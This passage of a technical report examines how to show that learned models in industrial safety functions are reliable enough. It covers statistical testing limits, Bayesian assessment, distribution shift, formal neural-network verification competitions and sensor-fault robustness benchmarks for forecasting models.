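A press has the advantage of a simple safe state, which is to stay open. A separate check could stop it whenever the image was too dark or the camera had moved. This backup design, from TR 5469, would deal with many faults. It would not help with the new gloves, because the image would be sharp but the network would fail to recognise a hand.

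A human in the loop would not help either, since nobody could watch the video and react before the press closed. By the railway team's standard, the manufacturer should keep the light barrier. The aviation study has more guidance on testing the camera. But the camera's task is more like finding dents in aircraft than reproducing a collision-avoidance table, because no list gives the right answer for every possible image.

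The manufacturer could keep the light barrier as the safety function and let the camera stop the press earlier, when a hand is approaching. The camera would then be at level C, because it would reduce how often the barrier has to stop the press. In principle the network would still have to be in Class I or II, but this would matter much less, since the barrier would meet the safety target without the camera. The camera must not be able to override the barrier, so the press would still stop whenever a metal sheet crossed the beams.

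## What statistics and formal proof can establish

To reach SIL 2, the camera guarding the press could miss at most 8 hands in a million. Its manufacturer could try to show this with a long test, or by proving mathematically that the network gives the right answer for every image in a defined set. The test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and the proof holds only for the defined set.

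### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose a safety function fails with probability *p* each time the plant needs it, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it passes *n* demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that *p* is below 0.001, the test must be long enough that a function no better than this would probably fail it. Engineers often accept a 5% chance of being fooled, which they call 95% confidence:

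0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, supporting a claim of a small failure probability *p* at 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* demands without a failure. A claim of 1 in 100 takes about 300 demands, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The press camera would have to recognise about 375,000 hands without a miss. If one failure occurs during the test, the number of demands needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim rises to about 4,700.

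The 95% describes the test, not the function. A function that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so a company that tests 20 such functions should expect to approve one.

For a function in continuous use, engineers count hours instead of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt), and the same 5% limit gives t ≈ 3/λ. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, requires

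3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours,

or about 34,000 years. A thousand identical copies would need 34 years, as long as nobody updated the software in the meantime.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although Part 7 states that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. For a safety trip that rarely acts, demonstrating SIL 4 requires at least 30,000 demands without a failure, which a simulator might supply. For a function in continuous use, testing alone cannot satisfy the recommendation.

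### Two papers from 1993

The standard arguments against relying on tests come from two papers published in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

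Butler and Finelli, the two NASA researchers, then looked for ways to shorten the testing. Testers normally repair a program after each failure, so they might extrapolate its future reliability from the improvement so far. The researchers fitted a curve to one program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six repairs. By that curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

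A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit, so testers need a long failure-free run after the last repair before they can trust the software. A learned model needs the same failure-free run after every retraining.

Another shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in only about 3 of every 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams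 with no contact tend to fail on the same ones.

Two learned models could show the same pattern. Suppose 1% of readings are hard, and each model fails on a tenth of the hard readings and never on the rest. Each model then fails 1 time in 1,000. If they failed independently, they would both fail 1 time in a million. In fact they both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 readings,

which is 100 times as often.

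Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft target takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. They set this exception aside because flight controls receive inputs quickly, but it applies to many industrial trips. The example fuel tank needs its trip about once a century, and a computer could simulate 3,000 overfills in five minutes.

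Finding 3,000 realistic overfills is then difficult. At one overfill per 100 tank-years, the test would need 300,000 tank-years of records from real tanks. A simulator is quicker, but it generates both the gauge readings and the "true" level that testers compare with the model's estimate. If the simulator's physics is wrong, the model can pass every test and still be wrong about the real tank. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that it now matters more whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right.

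### Adding prior evidence

The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini treats reliability as a question of belief. An assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as test results arrive. If the assessor starts with no opinion at all and the system runs for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for a further *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Testers would have to run it for 100 million hours without a failure before it had a 50% chance of lasting another 100 million.

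A stronger prior belief helps, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. Suppose the assessor wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. In the simplest version of the model, the failure-free hours of testing are added to the median life that the assessor believed in beforehand. The assessor must therefore already believe in a median of 999,000 hours, and the test supplies the other 0.1%.

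A supplier's good record doesn't justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short.

Littlewood and Strigini explained in 2011 that the limit they had meant depends on the system and on the evidence available. They rejected the reading of some later authors, who treated these results as a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They also now give more weight to evidence of good development practice. They argue that such evidence gives little help in judging whether a program fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000, but that good practice makes it more likely that the program has no faults at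 all and so will never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how to combine that belief with a clean test. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a program has no faults, and it then passes 3,000 demands. If it does have faults, let *q* be its probability of failure on demand. The chance that it passes another 3,000 is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)⁶⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰].

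Nobody knows *q*, but the assessors can use the value that makes the program least likely to pass the second test. A program with a large *q* would almost certainly have failed the first test, and one with a tiny *q* would probably pass both. The worst value is about 1 in 4,200, and even then the program has a 97.4% chance of passing the second test. Without the prior evidence, the chance was only 50%.

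Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends it by calculating the worst result over a collection of prior beliefs, so assessors don't have to defend one exact belief.

The improvement from 50% to 97.4% depends on the 90% figure, which someone has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had gathered little evidence on how well its recommended methods work. For instance, nobody had collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

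The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 demands were independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Plant data are often strongly correlated. If engineers cut 30 recorded start-ups into 3,000 short stretches, and the model either handles all of a start-up or fails throughout it, they have only 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure support a failure probability of about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes doubts about independence in the calculation.

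A more basic problem with learned models is that a soft sensor with a measurable error rate isn't fault-free. The 90% confidence that it is fault-free therefore drops to 0%, and the 97.4% guarantee is lost. Developers can partly recover the guarantee by defining failure more narrowly. For example, a tank-level model is always slightly wrong, but it might never read more than 20 centimetres too low. Assessors could then reasonably ask how confident they are that this dangerous error never occurs within the operating domain.

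### When service differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that demands in service come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose instead that the test data have distribution P and the demands in service have distribution Q, and let F be the set of cases that the model gets wrong. The model's failure probability is P(F) in testing and Q(F) in service. The same model will therefore fail more often in service if the cases in F are more common there.

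The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A.

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no cases in common. Since F is one of the sets that A can be, it follows that

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

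The failure probability can therefore rise by as much as the distance between the distributions, and it does so if the model fails on exactly the cases that have become more common. The bound also covers concept shift if each case consists of an input and its correct output.

Suppose a model fails once in a million demands during steady running and 1 time in 5 during start-up. Start-ups make up 0.01% of the test data but 1% of service. The failure probabilities are

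test: 0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000021
service: 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0020.

Failures rise from about 2 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000, or 95 times as often. If each operating mode is otherwise unchanged, the distance between the distributions is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, so the bound on the failure probability is almost 1 in 100. The actual probability is about a fifth of that, because the model still gets four out of five start-ups right.

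A standard test would probably miss the problem. If testers draw 3,000 independent demands from the test data, the sample has a 74% chance of containing no start-ups, and the model has a 94% chance of passing without a failure. After a pass, the testers would claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The claim would be correct for the test distribution, but in service the model would fail at twice the claimed limit.

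Drawing more demands from the same records doesn't solve this. Even if a model passed a billion tests, a shift of 0.0099 could still produce a failure probability of 0.0099. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 using the bound alone, engineers would need to know that the shift was below 0.001, which is hard to establish. By the rule of 3/p, they would need some 3,000 independent records from service, none showing a particular new condition, just to be 95% confident that the condition made up less than 1 in 1,000 demands in service.

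If engineers know that start-ups matter, they can test them separately. The model in the example fails so often during start-up that 14 independent start-ups have a 96% chance of revealing a failure. If start-ups make up 1% of service and a model almost never fails in steady running, its overall failure probability stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as it fails on fewer than 1 start-up in 10. Testers can support that start-up failure rate with 29 start-ups without a failure. If start-ups become more frequent, they can recalculate the overall probability without repeating any tests. Separate testing only works for conditions that engineers have identified.

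### Proof over a box of inputs

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, regardless of how often each one occurs. The result therefore still holds if the plant's mix of inputs changes, as long as every input stays within that set.

A network with one neuron is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and its output is

y = 3 − max(0, 2a − b).

The neuron calculates 2a − b and replaces a negative result with zero. If the two instruments read a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, the neuron gives 1.5 and *y* is also 1.5. Suppose *y* must never exceed 2, and each reading may be off by up to 0.1. Engineers can apply the formula to the whole range of each input instead of a single value. The smallest value of 2a − b comes from the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, and the largest value comes from the largest *a* and the smallest *b*.

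| Quantity | Readings within 0.1 | Readings within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| b | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2a − b | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| y | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

With an uncertainty of 0.1, *y* stays between 1.2 and 1.8, so it can't exceed the limit of 2. This proof covers infinitely many combinations of readings without testing any of them. With an uncertainty of 0.3, *y* can reach 2.4. The inputs a = 0.7 and b = 0.8 produce that value, so they are a counterexample to the property. The proof works up to an uncertainty of one sixth, or about 0.17.

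For larger networks, simple intervals become too wide because they ignore how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output *a*, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Proofs that use this range are still valid because it contains the true result, but the range may be too wide to prove some properties that hold.

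Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, deal with this in two ways. They bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, which keeps track of how different neurons depend on the same inputs. When the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem, for example into one case where a neuron's sum is positive and another where it is negative, and solve each part separately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the best programs now combine these methods and run them on graphics processors.

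Splitting can take a very long time. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative sums, although most neurons can't change sign within a small box. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are this size, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify their properties, some checks took days and a few never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a time limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47.

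### Which networks verifiers can handle

The annual competition gives the clearest picture of what is feasible. Its organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each property. The 2025 winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, had these results on five sets of networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
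| Power-flow models | 4,000 to 680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The verifier settled every property of VGG16, which has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, partly because some of those properties let only a single pixel change. Transformers use more complicated arithmetic than ordinary image networks. The designers of the transformer tests had also removed the properties that were easy to prove or refute, so the 62.5% that the verifier settled understates how it would do on a random selection.

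The 2026 competition was larger, with 553 networks and 3,618 properties. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the same maximum as the year before. More teams were willing to attempt the power-flow, transformer and VGG16 networks, which moved from an optional track to the regular one. The regular track requires votes from at least half of the participants.

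The remaining-life networks are the best industrial example. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, trained three of them to estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical component will last, so that airlines can replace parts when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the network's 400 to 800 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when a reading gets steadily worse, or to stay within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs.

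Six of the seven verifiers settled all 62 properties and found 23 of them false. The results show engineers exactly which inputs break which property, but they don't make the networks unusable, since the tests included severe disturbances. Collins offered the networks as a realistic exercise for future avionics, so the results are not evidence that any airline relies on such proofs. The tests also changed at most 16 inputs, and a drifting sensor could affect more because the network receives readings from many successive moments.

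The power-flow networks are closer to a grid operator's work. They predict generator settings for a given demand, and the verifier checks whether small changes in demand could make the prediction violate limits on voltage, generation or line loading by more than a set tolerance. Their designers acknowledge that the changes in demand it checks do not exactly match physical laws, so a proof may cover some demands that could never occur and leave out others that could.

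Companies can also test such properties without proving them. *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes AIMOS, a program that changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. CEA-List used it to compare how Renault's models for inspecting rear-axle welds responded to increasingly blurred images. It also checked whether 45 ACAS Xu networks gave mirror-image advice for mirror-image approaches, and 42 of them did so more than 95% of the time. Such figures help companies choose between models, but they don't rule out a dangerous case between the ones AIMOS tried.

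### Can engineers trust the verifier?

Some verifiers report proofs of properties that are false. The 2025 competition included a set of 50 false properties designed to have counterexamples that are hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA, which came fourth, reported proofs for 18. The overall winner found counterexamples to all 50.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a plant's computer rounds each result, so a proven property can still fail in use. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample as fully valid only if it violated the property on a fixed reference system, with no tolerance. They put near misses, within 0.0001, in a separate category that can't overturn another program's proof. Engineers can allow for rounding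 by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.9 instead of 2.

The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, which two researchers produced in about two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its competition score gives a safety assessor only part of the reason to trust its proofs. Kaulen and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. The assessor could then rely on the checker, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

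### Why a proof stops at the edge of the box

The proof for the one-neuron network covers the box of readings within 0.1 of a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the neuron's sum is negative, so it outputs 0 and *y* is 3, far above the limit. The proof still holds because this input is outside the box. A wider box would have revealed the problem, but the engineers had to choose the box before they could prove anything about it.

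Small boxes can rarely cover a plant's whole range. Suppose a soft sensor has ten inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and engineers prove a property within 0.05 of each recorded reading. Each box spans a tenth of each input's range, or 0.1¹⁰ of the total volume. A million non-overlapping boxes would cover 0.01% of that volume. They would cover a much larger share of normal operation, because readings cluster near the set points, but start-ups and faults would mostly fall outside the boxes.

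For a few small systems, engineers can prove a property over the full range. Each safety certificate in the competition, for example, has to show that a controller that starts in a safe state stays in one, for every state within fixed bounds. These systems have only two to six state variables, and half of the certificates failed. The proofs also rely on a mathematical description of how the controlled machine moves.

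Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. If a verifier proves that a level estimate stays between 18 and 19 metres for all gauge readings within set ranges, the tank's true level may still be outside 18 to 19 metres. A gauge that reads half a metre low can produce readings well within the set ranges, so the proof will still hold even though the estimate is wrong.

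Where the description is accurate, a proof can be combined with the bound under shift. If it rules out every dangerous failure inside a box B, failures can only happen outside it, so

Q(F) ≤ Q(outside B).

The engineers then need to know only how often the plant's readings leave the box, which a runtime monitor could detect, and not how the readings are distributed inside it. In the start-up example, a box that covered all steady running would leave 1% of demands outside, so the proof alone would guarantee a failure probability of no more than 1 in 100. To reach 1 in 1,000, the engineers would have to extend the box to cover most start-ups. Since the model fails on a fifth of them, the verifier should then return a counterexample. The developers would probably have found the same problem by running 14 trial start-ups.

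## Experiments with faulty sensors

Test results and proofs depend on which inputs researchers choose to include. Faulty readings are easy to include because researchers can take a recording from working equipment, alter some readings on a computer and run a model on both versions.

### Scrambled readings

Benedick (2022), in *Towards a Unified and Robust Data-Driven Approach*, planned experiments with faulty sensors with Cebi, a Luxembourg maker of electromechanical parts. Cebi's factory had no suitable data yet, so the thesis used 20 public sensor datasets. Its models classify recordings and do not forecast.

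Benedick simulated two network faults: readings that arrive in the wrong order and readings that are lost. For the first, a program swapped up to 20% of the readings with others up to ten places away. For the second, it deleted up to 20% and filled each gap with the average of the neighbouring readings. Of the 53 models that were over 90% accurate on clean data, 5 lost more than 1% accuracy when readings were missing, and 43 did when readings were swapped. That second number rose to 49 when an algorithm searched for damaging swaps instead of choosing them at random, so the random tests had missed weaknesses in at least six models.

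The results also didn't carry over to new equipment. At the strongest setting, a deep network called ResNet lost about 30% accuracy on average, and a simpler one, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), lost about 3%. Benedick then recorded data from a light sensor that identifies coloured parts in a small model factory. On that data, the MLP lost up to about 12% and ResNet about 1%. The original comparison was uneven because the MLP had been accurate enough to test on only 4 datasets, while ResNet had been accurate enough on 13.

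Benedick also used features of a dataset, such as its length and number of classes, to try to predict whether swaps would harm a model. On the model factory, the predictions for the MLP were right only 12% of the time, far worse than guessing. They were based mostly on data where swaps did little harm to the MLP. To learn how a fault affects a model, a plant has to test that model on the plant's own data.

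### Nine forecasters and ten disturbances

In 2025, Windmann and colleagues tested forecasting models on six datasets. These cover the electricity use of 321 customers, a German water supply, a water circulation test rig, a scaled-down water treatment plant, and an electricity transformer recorded both hourly and every 15 minutes. The two transformer datasets cover the same two years, so the six datasets represent five systems, two of which are test facilities.

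Each model predicted the next 30 time steps from the previous 90. The researchers trained over 10,000 versions of nine model types and kept the best version of each type for each dataset. They then applied their ten disturbances to 10% of the sensors. The table gives averages over the six datasets, with the standard deviation across datasets after the ± sign. A robustness score of 1 means the disturbances did not worsen the predictions.

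| Model | Kind | Clean error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.259 ± 0.181 | 0.275 ± 0.246 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.355 ± 0.201 | 0.475 ± 0.267 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.358 ± 0.212 | 0.475 ± 0.258 |
| RIMs | Modular recurrent | 0.387 ± 0.225 | 0.589 ± 0.286 |
| MLP | Plain network | 0.392 ± 0.246 | 0.458 ± 0.249 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.436 ± 0.283 | 0.450 ± 0.281 |
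| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 ± 0.321 | 0.595 ± 0.354 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 ± 0.368 | 0.641 ± 0.341 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 ± 0.730 | 0.519 ± 0.380 |

DLinear, which forecasts with weighted sums of past readings, had the lowest error on clean data and the lowest robustness score. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the data in time order and keeps a memory of it, had the highest robustness score but nearly twice DLinear's error on clean data. Windmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that recurrent networks score well because they rely most on recent readings, so a disturbance early in the window affects the forecast less.

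The LSTM has the higher score, but it may not forecast better when a sensor fails. Each score is a product of ten numbers, so DLinear's 0.275 corresponds to about 0.88 per disturbance and the LSTM's 0.641 to about 0.96. Dividing the clean errors by these figures gives a typical error during a fault of about 0.29 for DLinear and 0.52 for the LSTM. If each model's whole drop in score came from a single disturbance instead, the errors under that disturbance would be about 0.94 and 0.78, and the LSTM would be the better choice. These are rough estimates from averages, but they show that the published scores aren't enough to determine which model a plant should use.

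Scores also vary widely between datasets. The LSTM leads the GRU by 0.046, but each model's score varies by about 0.35 from one dataset to another, so their ranking means little. The gap between the LSTM and DLinear is much wider, at 0.366, and is more likely to be real. Mamba has the fourth highest score of the nine, although the paper's discussion describes its robustness as poor.

The same experiment also includes a less artificial test, because the validation and test data come from separate periods. Without any disturbance, DLinear's error was 19% higher on the test data than on the validation data, and the LSTM's was 95% higher. Some increase is normal, because each model was chosen for doing well on the validation data. But the size of the LSTM's increase suggests that this model, which had the best score for sensor faults, coped badly with ordinary changes over time.

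### Choosing a model on clean data

SensorFault-Bench, the 2026 successor, has four forecasting tasks and eight simulated faults. For each type of trainable model, Windmann and colleagues tried up to 40 settings and kept the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. An engineer would normally have to choose this way too, because they wouldn't know which sensor will fail or how.

In the table below, each fault-time error is for the fault that hurt that model most.

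| Task | Input signals | Forecast | Lowest clean error | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 12 | Fine particles, 6 hours | GRU, 0.281 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | 65 | Power, 6 hours | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Electricity transformer | 7 | All signals, 96 hours | PatchTST, 0.431 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Motorway traffic | 862 | All signals, 96 hours | PatchTST, 0.453 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

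On three of the four tasks, the model with the lowest error on clean data does not have the lowest error during faults, but it comes close. Its error during faults is 8% above the lowest on the wind turbine, 3% on the transformer and 4% on traffic. On traffic, PatchTST and ModernTCN both do worst when data are missing, and PatchTST's error on clean data is 21% lower than ModernTCN's. At the tested severities, ModernTCN would have the lower average error only if data were missing about 80% of the time. When the researchers gave mild faults more weight, the same model had the lowest error both on clean data and during faults on every task except the transformer.

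The changes are larger further down the rankings. On the Beijing data, DLinear has the third-lowest error of seven models on clean data but the highest error during sensor faults, 0.536. TSMixer, a network built from simple layers, has the highest error on clean data but the second-lowest during faults.

Different versions of a single model provide the strongest evidence against relying on tests with clean data. The researchers repeated the training and selection with three random seeds, which change the starting values and the settings tried. For PatchTST on the Beijing data, the selected versions had clean errors between 0.330 and 0.338, but their worst degradation ratios were 1.35, 1.38 and 3.46.

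The researchers examined the 14 PatchTST versions that came within 3% of the best validation error for the seed with the bad result. Four of them combined a large internal width with a fast learning rate. A single spike in the readings hurt these four most, and their ratios averaged 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33, with almost the same clean error. The selection rule picked the worst of the 14, which had a fault-time error of 1.154. The runner-up had a fault-time error of 0.456, and its validation error was only 0.7% higher. Engineers could avoid such a mistake by shortlisting models on clean data and then testing them with simulated faults.

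### A foundation model and a stuck sensor

Chronos-2 is a foundation model, trained on a broad collection of data for use on many tasks. Windmann and colleagues used it without training it on the four benchmark tasks. On the Beijing data, its clean error was about the same as that of a rule that repeats the last value (0.349 against 0.353). On the wind turbine, it was slightly worse than that rule (0.401 against 0.389).

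Chronos-2 did better on clean traffic data, where its error was the third lowest. But its worst degradation ratio there was 1.91, the highest of the seven models, and its error during faults rose to 1.150, which only the rule that repeats the previous day's pattern exceeded. Chronos-2 also had the highest ratio on the transformer data, 1.45. Stuck sensors caused the largest degradation in both cases. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat signal comes from a broken sensor or a steady process, while the other networks had learned what was normal for each task.

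*TS-Fault* (2026), another benchmark, also found foundation models the most fragile, but in its tests they were the most accurate on clean data. It distinguishes faults in the observations from faults in the mechanism that generates them. The models' rankings on clean data were preserved under observation faults but changed under mechanism faults, which also caused all the catastrophic failures. SensorFault-Bench simulates only faulty observations, so a model that does well on it could still fail when the underlying mechanism changes.

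### Training against faults

Windmann and colleagues tested seven ways to make forecasting models more robust, comparing each modified model with an unmodified one of the same type. No method helped in every case, and the results for three of them show why.

In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly looks for small changes to the readings that increase the model's error, and the model learns from the altered readings. Fault augmentation adds simulated faults to the training data. The researchers used seven faults that were related to those in the test but not included in it, such as a drift that grows over time, so that the model would not train on the same faults it was tested on.

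Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) rescales each input window by subtracting a sensor's average over the window and dividing by the sensor's spread. After the model makes its forecast, RevIN reverses both steps. This helps when a signal's normal level changes over the months. However, if a tank gauge reads half a metre low throughout the window, RevIN removes the offset before the model receives the data and adds it back afterwards, so the forecast is also half a metre low. If the gauge is stuck for the whole window, its spread is zero and the forecast is almost flat. Windmann and colleagues think this may explain RevIN's results, though they did not isolate the cause.

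In each cell below, the first number is the average change in the worst degradation ratio and the second is the average change in fault-time error. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Task | Adversarial training | Fault augmentation | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | −0.136 / −0.038 | −0.039 / −0.007 | +0.053 / +0.025 |
| Wind turbine | −0.059 / −0.026 | −0.019 / −0.008 | +0.110 / +0.037 |
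| Electricity transformer | 0.000 / −0.005 | −0.001 / +0.002 | +0.124 / +0.010 |
| Motorway traffic | +0.023 / −0.016 | −0.025 / −0.026 | +0.267 / +0.071 |

Adversarial training reduced the ratio of fault-time error to clean error most on the first two tasks, where altered values such as noise did the most damage. On traffic, missing and frozen data did the most damage, and training on small changes to the readings prepares a model poorly for long gaps. The ratio rose on this task only because clean error fell more than fault-time error did. Across the four tasks and three random seeds, adversarial training lowered average fault-time error in 10 of 12 cases.

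The average for fault augmentation on traffic is misleading because PatchTST's ratio fell by 0.174, while the average for the other four models rose by about 0.01. A plant using one of those four would have had little reason to adopt the method.

RevIN is the method most likely to be chosen wrongly if methods are tested only on clean data. It reduced the clean error more than any other method, by 0.045 on the transformer data and 0.063 on the traffic data. But with all three seeds, it raised both the average ratio and the average fault-time error on every task. The harm depends on fault severity, since RevIN slightly lowered the fault-time error on the transformer and traffic data when mild faults had more weight.

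Averaging the forecasts of several models had smaller but more dependable effects. It lowered the average clean error in all 12 cases and the fault-time error in 11. The gains were usually a few per cent, and the degradation ratio sometimes rose. For a plant where the size of the errors matters, averaging is probably the safest of the seven methods to try first.

A model can do better still if its input shows which sensors have failed. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) simulated outages in three networks of motorway detectors and measured errors only at detectors that kept working. On one network, a model that combined all the detectors had a 42.9% lower error than one that treated each detector separately. When half the network failed, the program filled in average values for the missing detectors.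 This worsened the combined model's forecasts for the working detectors, and it became 7.4% worse than the separate model.

Shabanpour and colleagues hid some detectors during training and taught the model to reconstruct its internal description of them from the rest. With no data from half the detectors, the model kept a 42.0% advantage. However, this method needs a list of the failed sensors. Detectors that stop transmitting are easy to list, but a sensor can also fail while still giving plausible readings, as the gauge at Buncefield did when it stuck.

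### What simulated faults leave out

All these experiments generate faults from formulas, but real instruments can fail in other ways. At Texas City, the level reading fell for hours while the true level rose, and none of the eight faults in SensorFault-Bench is designed to reproduce this. Windmann and colleagues call for field studies that compare model rankings under simulated and recorded faults. Until a plant has made that comparison on its own records, it can treat a bad result as a warning, but a good result is much weaker evidence that a model will handle real faults.

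The scores also do not reflect how often each fault occurs, which can determine whether a model is acceptable. On the traffic data, Chronos-2's error rises by at most 12% when a fault alters the recorded values, but by 91% when sensors stick. Chronos-2 might therefore be a reasonable choice for a site whose sensors tend to drift, but a poor one if they tend to stick.

Real faults can also occur together, but the benchmark tests one kind at a time. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor. The hazard itself can also cause faults, as in a fusion experiment, where the plasma can collapse suddenly and the heat and electromagnetic shocks corrupt sensor readings just beforehand, when operators need them most. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) therefore simulates whole groups of sensors failing together and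 sensors failing close to a collapse.

A recording can't respond to a model's mistakes either. Suppose a controller closes the inlet valve of the example fuel tank when the forecast level reaches a limit. The level rises 4 centimetres a minute, so a forecast that is 10 centimetres low delays the closure by two and a half minutes and lets in another 50 cubic metres of fuel. In a replayed recording, the valve closes when it originally did, whatever the forecast, so the test measures only the 10-centimetre error. To measure the extra fuel, engineers need a simulator that includes the controller, or a trial on real equipment.

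Average errors are also a poor measure of safety. Suppose a model has a squared error of 0.20 on each of 10,000 clean test windows. A fault leaves 9,990 of them unchanged but raises the squared error to 25 on the other ten, so those forecasts miss by five standard deviations. The average rises only to about 0.225, a degradation ratio of 1.12. That ratio would look good in SensorFault-Bench, even if each of the ten misses could overfill a tank. Squaring also removes the direction of an error, so forecasts half a metre too high and half a metre too low count the same, although only the low one keeps the valve open.

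## Experiments with unseen attacks, machines and lighting

The sensor-fault experiments altered readings but kept the equipment and the types of event the same in training and testing. Plants also face previously unrecorded attacks, replace worn parts and change their lighting. How researchers divide their data into training and test sets determines whether a test includes such changes, and can make the same model look nearly perfect or nearly useless.

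### Leaving an attack out of training

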